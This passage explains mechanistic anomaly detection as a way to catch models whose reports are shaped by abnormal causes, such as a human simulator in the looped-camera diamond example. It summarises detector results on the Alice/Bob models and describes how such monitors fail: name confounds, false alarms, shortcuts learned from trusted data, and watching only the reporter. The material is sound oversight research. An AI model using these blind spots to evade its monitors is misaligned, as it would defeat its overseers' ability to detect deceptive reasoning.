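In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a less demanding approach, *mechanistic anomaly detection*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes it as using a model's internal activity to flag actions taken for abnormal reasons, even when nobody can say what those reasons are. The camera normally shows a diamond because one is in front of it, but after a thief loops the feed, it shows one because he copied a recording. An ideal detector would flag the loop whether or not the diamond was still there, so it would catch the simulator's answers that are true by luck as well as its false ones.

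Christiano and colleagues had already illustrated the idea with a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Usually it looks the same because nothing has happened to it, but it could also look the same because someone has swapped it for a matching chair.

A detector starts from examples that people trust. One method records a list of numbers from the model's activity for each example, then calculates their average, $\mu$, and a matrix, $\Sigma$, that describes how they vary together. It gives a new example $x$ the score

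$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

For a single number, this is how many standard deviations the example is from the average. Mallen and colleagues fitted such a detector to Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

Johnston and colleagues suspected that such detectors were partly responding to the name. Every trusted example contained "Alice", so any other name looked unusual. They retrained models with 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted examples. Detection became harder or no easier on nearly every set of questions. Some detectors still did well on some tasks, but none worked for all models and tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores on questions other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

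They also reported separate results for questions on which Bob's faulty rule gives the correct answer. These are the experiment's closest equivalent to lucky answers, and checking only the answers would miss them. On Mistral 7B, one detector had an average AUROC of 0.93 on these questions and 0.96 on those where Bob was wrong. On Llama, it scored 0.81 and 0.77, respectively. So it could often detect Bob's correct answers about as well as his errors. However, this method also used unlabeled test examples, including Bob's, and the detector may have responded to the model's representation of which character was answering rather than to the faulty rule.

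Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if tampering were rare. Suppose a thief tampers with 1 scene in 1,000, and a detector flags 90% of those scenes and 5% of the others. Fewer than 2 in 100 of its alarms would be real. The rest might have unusual but harmless causes, such as a new kind of lock or a question harder than any in the trusted examples. The detector would also miss a shortcut that produced the answers in the trusted examples, because it would treat that shortcut as normal.

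A detector must also be able to tell when two answers have the same cause. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that current methods can identify which features are active in a network, but not which mechanisms. This is close to the generality problem. If engineers describe mechanisms too narrowly, every answer has a new cause. If they describe them too broadly, a looped feed and a live one count as the same cause because both make the camera show a diamond.

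It also matters which part of the system the detector monitors. When a thief loops the feed, a human simulator still works out from the video what a person would believe. The change is in how the predictor arrives at the video, so a detector that monitored only the reporter would find nothing unusual.
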